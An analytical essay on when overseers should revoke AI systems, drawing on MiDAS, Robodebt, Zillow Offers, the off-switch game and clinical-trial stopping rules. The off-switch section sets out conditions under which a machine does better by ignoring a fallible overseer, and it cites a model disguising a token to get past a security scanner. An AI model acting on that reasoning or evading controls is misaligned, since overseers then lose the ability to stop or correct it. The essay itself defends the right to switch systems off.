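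The hardest errors to price are the benefits lost when overseers revoke a system. Suppose a hospital withdraws a program that finds five more cancers a year than its radiologists find alone. Five patients a year then get a late diagnosis, but none can show that the program would have caught their tumour, so none claims compensation from the hospital.

Uncounted third-party harm and missing figures can make either the system or its fallback look better than it is, depending on whose errors are left out. Leaving out the benefits lost by revoking the system always makes revocation look better than it is.

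### A model of the decision

Let *s* and *f* again stand for the harm from the system and from its fallback, now measured per year. The overseer bears a share *a* of the system's harm and a share *b* of the fallback's. An overseer who considers only the harm they bear themselves revokes the system when *a* × *s* is greater than *b* × *f*. As before, revoking the system reduces total harm when *s* is greater than *f*.

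| | Case 1: the system is better | Case 2: the system is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from the system (*s*) | 50 | 100 |
| Harm from the fallback (*f*) | 100 | 50 |
| Overseer's share of the system's harm (*a*) | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Overseer's share of the fallback's harm (*b*) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost to the overseer of keeping the system | 45 | 5 |
| Cost to the overseer of revoking it | 20 | 25 |
| Decision | Revoke | Keep |

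Both overseers know the true harms, and both choose the worse option. In case 1, the overseer would keep a system only if it caused less than about 22% of the fallback's harm, the ratio of *b* to *a*. In case 2, the ratio is 10, so the overseer would keep a system that caused nearly ten times as much harm as its fallback.

An overseer can choose well while bearing only a small share of the harm, as long as that share is the same whether they keep or revoke the system. An overseer who bore 5% either way would keep the system in case 1 and revoke it in case 2. Small shares are still a problem if switching is expensive, because the overseer often pays the whole cost. With a 5% share, revoking the worse system saves the overseer 2.5 a year and everyone else 47.5. If the switch costs the overseer 3 and they look only one year ahead, they will keep the system.

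### MiDAS and Robodebt

Governments in Michigan and Australia each ran an automated system whose errors fell mainly on people claiming benefits.

| | MiDAS (Michigan) | Robodebt (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Period of automated decisions | October 2013 to August 2015 | Mid-2015 to November 2019 |
| People affected | About 40,000 wrongly accused of fraud | About 433,000 with illegitimate debts |
| Errors | The state reversed 85% of fraud findings made by the computer alone | The government reduced every debt based on averaged income to zero |
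| Who paid first | Claimants, through penalties, garnished wages and seized tax refunds | Welfare recipients, who repaid about A$750 million |
| Who paid later | The state: $20.8 million in refunds and a $20 million settlement | The government: refunds, cancelled debts and compensation |
| What ended it | The agency switched the feature off as complaints and appeals grew | The government gave up averaging while facing legal challenges |

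The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $52 million (Bridge Michigan, 2024). According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.* (FindLaw), the software flagged suspicious claims and sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who failed to return it, or who chose certain multiple-choice answers, received a finding of fraud that became final unless they protested within 30 days. The law set penalties of 400% (Associated Press, 2017), so an overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest.

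The fallback had been lenient. Carr (2024) writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the state's auditor had found the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". This is close to case 2, because the auditor criticised the agency when its staff missed fraud, while a false accusation did little harm to the agency and a great deal to the accused person.

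The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from a first review, in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. The 85% in the table is a better figure because it covers 40,195 such findings. Its source, the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), also says that most people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The agency may have been right to demand repayment from them but wrong to penalize them.

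The same review reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings, in cases that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. This is the nearest thing to a record of how the human fallback performed, though a poor one because the computer selected which cases the investigators saw. It suggests that human involvement would have prevented many of the false findings, but that many others would have remained.

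A false accusation could even bring the agency money, because penalties and interest went into a fund it administered. Gielczyk (2019) reports in *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* that the balance grew from $3.1 million at the end of the 2010–11 financial year to $160.1 million seven years later. In the model, an overseer who gains from an error has a negative *a*, and no amount of harm to claimants would give them a financial reason to stop. But the fund's revenue was already rising before MiDAS, some of it came from employers, and Gielczyk says nobody knows how much the wrongly accused contributed. The agency also stopped the automatic findings while annual revenue was still rising, so the money did not prevent revocation, though it may have delayed it.

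Appeals did shift some of the burden to the state, which had to hold the hearings. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings four months later. Claimants, lawyers and journalists were also pressing the agency at the time, so the dates alone do not show how much the backlog influenced the decision.

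The larger bills came long after the decision. The refunds came from the penalty fund and the unemployment trust fund, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), and only returned money the state should not have taken. The settlement was a real extra cost, but a judge gave it final approval only in January 2024. The AI Incident Database mentions a list of about 8,100 eligible people, while Carr puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000. Split among 8,100 people, the settlement would average only about $2,500 each before legal fees, and Carr describes claimants who had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

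An official in 2014 could not have known that the state would face even this bill. The state argued for years that claimants could not sue it for damages for violating their constitutional rights, until the Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The federal appeals court held two of the agency's supervisors immune from the remaining claims against them. One of the two, the agency's director, did lose her post in January 2017, but she had taken it six months after the launch.

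Michigan only partly revoked MiDAS, which went on flagging claims, but trained staff had to review every potential fraud case. This arrangement also harmed claimants. By December 2022 the agency had not paid claims connected with nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. Waiting a year for a correct decision can harm an unemployed person as much as a wrong decision. Human review was not the only cause of the delays, since the pandemic had brought an exceptional number of claims.

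Australia's Robodebt scheme was simpler, a fixed rule with no machine learning. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, so the rule assigns them A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and they appear to owe money.

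Anyone who has had irregular work can see the mistake in income averaging. The Robodebt Royal Commission called it a "patently unreliable methodology" in its preface (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). We can therefore learn little from Robodebt about how well overseers understand complicated models. It is better evidence about incentives, because ignorance of how the system worked is a weak excuse. An equally bad fault in a machine-learning system would be harder to demonstrate and might last longer.

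The government had hoped Robodebt would save billions, according to The New Daily (2023). Each false debt looked like progress towards that target until someone challenged it, so the errors improved the figures ministers could use to judge the scheme. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but the government continued for almost three more years. During that time, tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*), but each loss cost the government only one person's debt.

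A class action threatened to make the government pay for all of the errors. Lawyers announced it in September 2019. That same month, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that averaging was unlawful, and the government abandoned the practice in November. The 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily, but only A$112 million of that was compensation. The rest was refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025, almost six years after the scheme ended, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

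### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, had to pay for its system's mistakes. Its Zillow Offers business, launched in 2018, relied on software to estimate what houses would sell for, then bought, renovated and resold them. On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced it would close the business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, expected to lose between $240 million and $265 million more in the fourth, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

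If Zillow paid $20,000 too much for a house, it lost $20,000 and the seller gained it. Other people lost very little from the pricing errors themselves, so Zillow bore at least the full cost. It closed the business quickly, about a month after the bad quarter ended. But in 2019 and 2020 it had accepted losses of roughly $300 million a year on buying and selling houses in order to grow. An overseer who pays for errors can evidently still tolerate losses it has planned for.

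The pricing model was part of the problem, because Zillow had bought houses for more than it later expected to sell them for. Managers may have made this worse. That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Zillow had raised its offers above the estimates of its software and analysts in order to buy more houses.

The market alone does not explain the loss. American house prices were still rising that autumn, although more slowly, and Zillow's rival Opendoor bought more houses than Zillow in the third quarter (about 15,000 to 9,680) without a comparable write-down. Zillow also had too few workers to renovate its houses on time, so it was exposed to price changes for longer.

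Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave volatility as the main reason for closing the home-buying business. The company had found house prices much less predictable than it expected, and he thought expanding the business would make earnings too unstable. If Zillow aimed for a 2% profit on each house, and its forecast of the whole market had a typical error of 5% in either direction, it would lose money in about a third of all periods. Buying more houses would not reduce this risk, since the same error would affect them all. Opendoor's later results support Barton, as Opendoor lost $928 million in a single quarter when the housing market turned in 2022.

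Bad prices and rushed buying probably explain why Zillow did worse than Opendoor in 2021. Volatility better explains why Zillow closed the business instead of repairing the model. It is harder to say whether closing was right. A few months later, Zillow reported that it was selling its remaining houses faster and on better terms than it had predicted, so the early estimate of the damage was too pessimistic. But Opendoor's losses suggest that Zillow avoided a worse year by leaving.

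### The bill for waiting

No company or agency is billed for the good that a revoked system would have done, so researchers have to estimate it. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared three policies for driverless cars, which would allow their sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They modelled road deaths under many combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would improve, how quickly people would adopt them and how much people would drive.

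In the short term, the early launch saved more lives in nearly all the combinations, sometimes hundreds of thousands. In the long term it saved more lives in all of them, sometimes more than half a million.

Only a small part of that benefit comes from the cars being 10% safer at launch. About 37,000 people a year were dying on American roads at the time. If driverless cars took over a fifth of all driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 740 lives a year. To save hundreds of thousands of lives, the cars have to become much safer and much more common sooner than they would if the government waited. If early use doesn't speed up improvement, the benefit of an early launch is likely to be much smaller.

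Confirming that the cars' death rate was 10% lower would also be very hard. It would take around 50 billion miles of driving by the method used in *Driving to Safety*, so a government applying the rule would have to rely on estimates and might admit cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) to relying on the average at all. Cars that kill fewer people overall could still kill more pedestrians, who would bear extra risk for the sake of the passengers.

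Kalra and Groves studied when to launch a system, but their reasoning also applies to revoking one if the system is already better than its fallback or soon will be, and if stopping it would slow its improvement. For instance, if Waymo's cars turn out to be safer than people on freeways, nobody will hold the California DMV responsible for the injuries its order failed to prevent. But a barely better system can also cause an early disaster that leads regulators to ban a whole class of systems for years, and the estimate should include the effects of that ban.

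### What changes when someone has to pay

Liability law raises *a* by requiring whoever makes or runs a system to pay for its harm. In case 2, raising *a* from 0.05 to 0.6 would lead the overseer to revoke the worse system, because the overseer would lose 60 by keeping it and 25 by revoking it. In case 1, the overseer already bears too much of the system's harm compared with the fallback's, so more liability would strengthen the reason to revoke the better system. Liability for a system's errors improves the decision only if there is similar liability for the fallback's errors.

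American makers of whooping-cough vaccine were in a position like case 1 in the 1980s. Parents who attributed their children's injuries to the vaccine sued, and some manufacturers stopped selling it. Nobody could sue a manufacturer for the whooping cough that its withdrawn vaccine would have prevented. In 1986 Congress created a programme that pays injured people from a tax on vaccines, without requiring them to prove that a manufacturer did anything wrong. This gives manufacturers less reason to leave the market. But the tax does not depend on a company's safety record, so it gives the company no reason to make its vaccine safer.

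A similar fund could compensate people whom an AI system harms while the overseer gathers evidence about it. That would answer part of the objection that a trial imposes its risks on people who never agreed to them. The fund would not help stop an overseer from keeping a bad system unless the operator had to pay more when the system caused more harm.

The European Union has extended liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. People can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. Someone who wrongly lost unemployment benefits and suffered no other harm could not claim under it.

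Insurance can turn a rare, enormous bill into an annual premium in the budget. This helps most with harms too infrequent for one overseer to count, because an insurer can pool the experience of many customers. The premium works as a price for errors only if it depends on how the system performs, since an operator with a flat premium pays the same whether its system improves or gets worse.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a very broad AI exclusion for several types of liability policy. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January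 2026.

These exclusions could push companies towards either mistake. Suppose a firm's AI causes $50,000 of liability a year and its staff would cause $100,000. If the insurer pays 80% of claims over staff errors and nothing for AI errors, and the premium is the same either way, the firm itself pays $50,000 a year with the AI and $20,000 with its staff. It therefore has a reason to go back to its staff, even though they would cause twice the harm to customers. A firm with few assets may make the opposite mistake. If it owns $200,000 and its AI could cause a $5 million loss, it can lose only $200,000, and its victims may have no insurer to claim from.

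Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, started selling insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, against losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Someone must therefore measure the tool before anything goes wrong, which many overseers neglect to do. Because the benchmark is the tool's own earlier performance, the policy would not pay out for a tool that had been worse than the staff from the start.

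### Evidence that price causes withdrawal

No study appears to isolate the effect of liability on whether overseers withdraw AI systems. Chappidi and Singh list fear of liability among the reasons for giving up AI projects, but their cases are descriptive, so we can't tell from them which projects would have survived without that fear.

The closest causal evidence comes from medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a surge in lawsuits against companies that supplied materials for implants. Implant patents then fell substantially compared with patents for other medical technologies, so liability can discourage an activity even among companies that nobody has sued. But the patent data don't show whether companies removed existing products, or whether patients were better or worse off with the alternatives.

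MiDAS, Robodebt and Zillow Offers fit the model but cannot prove it. Zillow differed from the two governments in many ways besides who paid for the errors. It reported to investors every quarter, had a profitable advertising business to return to, and did not need to admit that it had broken the law. Like the abandonment studies, this set of cases also omits systems that were withdrawn quietly, and an agency that dropped a harmful program without benefiting from the decision would be evidence against the model.

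Even within one case, the effect of putting a price on errors is hard to separate from other pressures. The Australian government received legal advice that Robodebt was unlawful in the same month it learned of the class action. It might have stopped the scheme because of the money, because of the law, or because it could no longer defend the scheme in public. To separate these reasons, researchers would need a change in liability that affected only some overseers, and a record of every system each group ran and how each system's fallback performed.

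## Whether revoking a better system is a mistake

Suppose an overseer pays in full for every error, whether the system or its fallback makes it, and the system is the better of the two. Revoking the system would then seem to be an obvious mistake. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. The system does better than its fallback over the long run.
2. The early losses do not overturn that estimate.
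3. The overseer should choose whatever minimises total expected harm.
4. Revocation gives up benefits that nobody can recover.

If the first three are true, the overseer should keep the system. The fourth explains why restoring it later does not undo the mistake. For example, if a patient's tumour is missed in March because the program that would have caught it was withdrawn, restoring the program in June does not give that patient the earlier diagnosis.

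Several writers have defended parts of this argument. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2025) review why people prefer human decision-makers even where algorithms generally do better. They write that this preference "appears to be a serious mistake". They chose "appears" because there may be a good reason to favour a human in a particular case, and they don't call the preference a mistake when nobody knows which does better. They mainly ask whether people will accept algorithms, so applying their view to revocation extends it. Kalra and Groves's estimates of the lives lost by waiting for near-perfect driverless cars support the fourth premise.

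### Better at what, and for whom

Sunstein and Gaffe call an algorithm better only in relation to a specified goal, which the people it affects may not share. They discuss a study of ride-hailing drivers who ignored an app's advice about where to look for passengers. The app's designers had built the algorithm to keep the whole fleet busy, not to raise each driver's income, so some drivers who seemed averse to it may have earned more by ignoring it.

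Even if everyone agrees on the goal, an average can hide a bad record for one group, as Waymo's could for freeways. The benefits program described earlier wrongly rejects 30 of every 1,000 claims, while caseworkers wrongly reject 50. The program's rate could be 120 per 1,000 for the self-employed, who make up a tenth of claimants, and 20 for everyone else. If the caseworkers' rate is 50 for both groups, the agency should send them the self-employed claims and leave the rest to the program. Wrongful rejections would then fall to 23 per 1,000, fewer than either would make alone. The objection therefore supports narrowing the program's use, and someone who accepts all four premises can agree.

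This reasoning can mislead an agency that examines many groups, because at least one is likely to have a bad record by chance. If the program is no worse than caseworkers for any of 20 groups, and the agency tests each group separately at the usual 5% level, there is up to a 64% chance that the program will look significantly worse for at least one. The agency should therefore choose the groups before launch, or find the cause of the errors before acting on them.

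Whether revoking is a mistake also depends on who would decide instead. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail decisions in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges and the best 10% outperformed it. Revoking the algorithm would be right only if one of those top judges took over the decision. Sunstein and Gaffe ask whether anyone could identify these judges in time to make use of this.

The claim that a system is better "over the long run" is also doubtful when the software changes every few weeks. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after launch, which is unlikely for AI agents. An overseer who claims that a system will do better for years is partly predicting how well its developer will test and repair future versions, so the developer's record of repairs is relevant evidence, along with the system's own record.

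### A fault of unknown size

An ordinary loss is usually weak evidence, but some losses reveal a fault that the earlier estimate did not cover. Suppose a complaint shows that the benefits program cannot read one kind of payslip and rejects everyone who submits it. The agency's figure of 30 wrongful rejections per 1,000 came from an audit that happened to include no such payslips. If 1% of claimants use them, the true figure is about 40 and the program is still better than the caseworkers. If 5% do, the figure is about 79 and the program is much worse. The break-even point is just over 2%, and the old audit does not show whether the actual share of claimants is above or below that.

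The agency can find out how large the fault is by counting the payslips, which may take a day or two. Until then it can send those claims to caseworkers, and it loses almost none of the program's benefit by doing so because the program was rejecting them all. A fault of unknown size is therefore a strong reason to investigate and restrict the system, but a weaker reason to remove it permanently.

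Some faults are much harder to measure. If an AI agent does something nobody thought it could do, there may be no records, such as payslips, from which to count the affected cases. Caseworkers have undiscovered faults too, but long experience lets overseers put some limit on how badly a caseworker is likely to fail. When they cannot put a comparable limit on the system's fault, the estimate that made the system look better no longer has much support. Early revocation can then be the right choice even for someone who cares only about minimising harm.

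### What people are owed besides fewer errors

Someone who loses an income may want, besides a low error rate, a reason they can dispute, an official who answers for the decision, and a say in whether a machine should judge them at all. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a common intuition that a person should decide matters such as bail, asylum and criminal sentences. They think this intuition may sometimes be a moral heuristic, a rule of thumb that can be wrong, and suggest that good data on outcomes could weaken it. They also warn that if people are most averse to algorithms in the gravest decisions, and algorithms make those decisions better than people do, the aversion will do the most damage there.

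But data on outcomes can't resolve the complaint of someone who had no way to contest the decision. Totals also don't show who is harmed by the errors. The 30 people whom the program wrongly rejects may not be among the 50 whom caseworkers would have wrongly rejected. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the program spares 50 people and harms 30 others whom caseworkers would have approved. An overseer who minimises total harm counts this as a gain of 20, but the 30 could reasonably ask why the agency was entitled to harm them in order to spare others.

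The 50 could ask the same question if the agency brought the caseworkers back. They never consented to be judged by caseworkers, and a hurried caseworker may explain as little as a program does. The agency can often keep the program and still provide written reasons and an appeal to a person. Where it can't, it has to decide how many additional wrongful rejections it would accept to have a person make each decision. Twenty more errors per 1,000 might seem acceptable for prison sentences but absurd for parking permits.

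People who regard a human decision as a right will not trade it for better outcomes, so they will reject the argument however good the data are. The third premise is therefore the weakest of the four as a general rule. It is more convincing for road injuries, because an injured pedestrian gains little from the driver having been human, provided that someone is liable either way.

Sunstein and Gaffe also discuss people who turn down an algorithm because they enjoy choosing for themselves, such as someone planning a holiday. That can be a good reason to accept a worse result for oneself, but not for the thousands of strangers affected by an overseer's decision.

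### What a short suspension costs

An overseer may lose few benefits by suspending a system briefly. If the agency handles 2,000 claims a week and suspends the program for two weeks when nothing was wrong with it, it can expect 80 additional wrongful rejections. Some of those claimants will win on appeal. It may be reasonable to accept these errors in order to rule out a serious fault.

This defence works only if the suspension ends. Cruise's suspension was legally temporary, but the company never regained its driverless permits. The longer a suspension lasts, the more likely staff are to leave and contracts are to lapse.

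Keeping a system can also destroy people's ability to do without it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but they also cite early studies that suggest the same is true of AI agents.

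If caseworkers lose skill without practice, a system can remain better than its fallback by making the fallback worse. Suppose the caseworkers' rate of wrongful rejections rises from 50 to 80 per 1,000 after three years without practice, while the program's rises from 30 to 60. The program still wrongly rejects 20 fewer claims per 1,000, so an overseer who compares the two each year will always keep it. But claimants now face 60 wrongful rejections per 1,000, up from 50 before the agency bought the program. An agency can avoid this by having caseworkers keep deciding a share of the claims while the program is in use.

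### The right to switch a system off

AI safety researchers have another reason to resist the argument, which is that overseers might be unable to stop a dangerous system in time if they first had to prove that its fallback was better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a system pursuing a goal may also have a reason to resist being stopped, because it can't achieve the goal once it has been stopped.

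*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models the conditions under which a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has a plan that may be good or bad for the human. Its goal is to do what is best for her, but it is unsure how much the plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or tell her about the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth zero to both of them.

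Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and the human always chooses correctly, she allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore has a reason to let her keep the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is unsure whether its plan is good always does best by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide.

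The result changes if the human makes mistakes. In the table below, she makes the wrong choice equally often whether the plan is good or bad.

| Human's chance of choosing wrongly | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 |
| 20% | 4 | 5.6 |
| 33% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |

If the human is wrong more than a third of the time, the robot does better by ignoring her. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. If it is 95% sure that the plan is good, it stops deferring once she is wrong more than about 10% of the time. If it is certain, one kind of mistake is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

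Their own model of human error is more realistic, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot's belief about the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its incentive to wait is then

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the plan, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises with the plan's value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first part is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second part is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random.

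Some overseers revoke a system after any embarrassing error, whether the system is good or bad. In the off-switch game, wrongful revocations waste a system's benefits and also give the machine a reason to stop deferring to the overseer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that whether the machine defers depends on how confident it is in its own decision and in the human's.

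Even when the overseer is perfectly rational, it may not be best for a machine to always defer if it knows things the overseer doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes code to delete files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code will work on. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best expected payoff is 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking, since a mismatch there does little harm, and asks only about code for the new version, which could crash the computer. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer less.

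These are simple games with one decision, in which the human and the machine want the same thing. Developers don't have to build real systems that reason this way. But the games show the danger of letting a system's compliance depend on its opinion of the overseer. A good system and a bad but overconfident one would both conclude that switching them off was a mistake, and the overseer most needs to be able to switch off the bad one. OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised an access token to get past a security scanner, which shows that a capable system may work around a control that blocks its task.

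Overseers should therefore have the right to revoke a system even when revoking it is unwise. Patients have a similar right to refuse treatment. A doctor may tell a patient that refusing is foolish, but may not operate anyway. The four-premise argument can give an overseer a good reason to leave a system running, but it doesn't give the system or its developer a reason to obstruct a shutdown. The overseer should still have to explain the decision afterwards. California's DMV already works this way, since its immediate orders stay in force while a company waits for its hearing.

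### How clinical trials use stopping rules

An overseer who is free to revoke a system can still do so for bad reasons, such as panic or a wish to avoid blame. A common proposal is to set the rules for revocation in advance, while everyone is calm and nobody knows which side the rules will favour. Medical researchers have used such rules for decades.

Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who see the results while the trial is running. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), its main responsibility is to recommend that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial. Before the trial starts, statisticians usually set stopping boundaries, the thresholds for repeated checks described earlier. Korn, Freidlin and Mooney describe these boundaries as a guide for the committee, which can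 continue the trial after a treatment crosses one or stop it before that happens.

The Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS) randomly assigned 2,763 women with heart disease to take either hormones or a placebo, and an independent board reviewed the data every three to six months. Many earlier studies had found less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause, but those women may have been healthier to begin with. Hulley, Grady and colleagues reported the HERS results in 1998 in *Randomized Trial of Estrogen Plus Progestin for Secondary Prevention*.

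In the first four months, the hormone group had heart attacks and deaths from heart disease at 2.3 times the placebo group's rate. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman write in *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention* that one part of this outcome seemed destined to cross the boundary. It had not crossed yet, and the trend contradicted the earlier research, so the board voted to continue.

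| Time since joining the trial | Rate of heart attacks and heart-disease deaths with hormones, relative to placebo |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.52 |
| Year 2 | 1.00 |
| Year 3 | 0.87 |
| Years 4 and 5 | 0.67 |
| Whole trial | 0.99 |

In the middle years, dangerous blood clots did cross their boundary, but the board still let the trial continue. It had the investigators warn the participants, take steps to reduce the risk and publish the finding. By the end of the trial, 34 women in the hormone group and 12 in the placebo group had had clots.

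Early losses in HERS gave a misleading picture of the total, but the board did not save a good treatment by continuing, because the treatment had no overall benefit for heart disease and caused clots. Hulley and colleagues advised against starting it for heart disease, though they thought women already on it might reasonably continue, given the better results in later years. NEJM Clinician reports that about 2.7 more years of follow-up also showed no benefit for the heart. The board got a convincing answer by continuing, but if the early harm was real, the women who had heart attacks in the first year did not benefit from the lower rate in the fourth.

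Waiting came closer to causing a disaster in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Doctors widely believed that suppressing these heartbeats would save lives. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* describes the monitoring board's meeting in September 1988, when 3 of the 576 patients in one group and 19 of the 571 in the other had died suddenly. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. Because the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected, it made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

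The group with 19 deaths was taking the drugs. By April 1989, two of the drugs had been linked to 33 sudden cardiac deaths, compared with 9 among patients on the matching placebos, and the board dropped both. A third drug stayed in the trial until 1991, when it too looked harmful. A binding rule would have protected patients by stopping the trial in September, because 3 deaths against 19 was beyond the boundary for harm. But that count left out deaths that had not yet been reported. With those included, it was 10 against 22, which was not beyond the boundary.

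Neither strict rules nor free judgement did better in both trials. A binding rule on clots would have ended HERS before it produced a clear result about the heart, while in CAST a binding rule would have saved lives. Committees also disagree. DeMets and colleagues say that split votes are very common, and that sponsors in three of the nine trials they introduce consulted a second committee before stopping. It seems best to require the overseer to act when the boundary is reached or publish reasons for not acting. Neither the developer nor the official who bought the system should make that choice.

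### What carries over to AI

The comparison group is the most useful thing to borrow. A benefits agency could send a random tenth of its claims to caseworkers and have auditors check both sets of decisions in the same way. Over 20,000 claims, the caseworkers would decide 2,000. If they wrongly reject 50 claims per 1,000 and the program wrongly rejects 30, the agency would have about a 98% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would cause about 40 additional wrongful rejections, but it would also keep the caseworkers in practice.

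Trials also record how many patients are in each group. The board in CAST could compare 3 deaths with 19 because it knew that the two groups were almost the same size. An overseer who learns of errors from complaints has only a count of errors, and also needs the number of claims processed, miles driven or conversations held to estimate the error rate.

Conditions for return matter even more for AI than for medicine. *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials* (2006) warns that investigators cannot undo a premature stop. An AI overseer usually can, but only if the plan says what evidence would be enough. A benefits agency's plan might look like this:

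| Event | Response | What ends the response |
|---|---|---|
| Errors pass a quarterly threshold | An independent panel recommends continuing, narrowing or suspending, and publishes its reasons | The program does at least as well as caseworkers on a fresh random sample |
| A new kind of error appears | Caseworkers take over the affected claims | Staff have counted the affected claims and tested the repair |
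| The program gets around a safeguard | The agency suspends it at once | Outside reviewers repeat the situation and the new safeguards hold |

Each suspension should also have a date by which the agency must decide, so that it does not become permanent by neglect.

Other parts of the method don't fit AI well. The pill in HERS stayed the same for the whole trial, but a developer may replace an AI system several times between two reviews. Overseers have to specify in the plan which updates restart the count. If every small update restarted it, the system would never reach a boundary, and a developer could escape a bad record by releasing a new version.

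Some AI systems cannot have a control group, because nobody did the task before or because customers would not accept being assigned at random. Medicine has this problem too. According to RAPS's *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance*, device makers complained that the FDA's draft guidance on monitoring committees overlooked trials without control arms. An overseer without a control group can use past records as a baseline, but people may have counted errors differently then.

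Stopping boundaries are least useful against rare catastrophes. By the end, the HERS board had 348 heart attacks and heart-disease deaths to compare, and CAST's planners expected at least 300 sudden deaths. Disasters are too rare to count like this, so a stopping rule has to rely on warning signs instead, such as a system getting around a safeguard without doing harm. Most such warnings will probably not precede a disaster, so the overseer will sometimes suspend a system that was better than its fallback. Suspending on these warnings can still be the right policy if the suspension is short and the disaster would have been irreversible.
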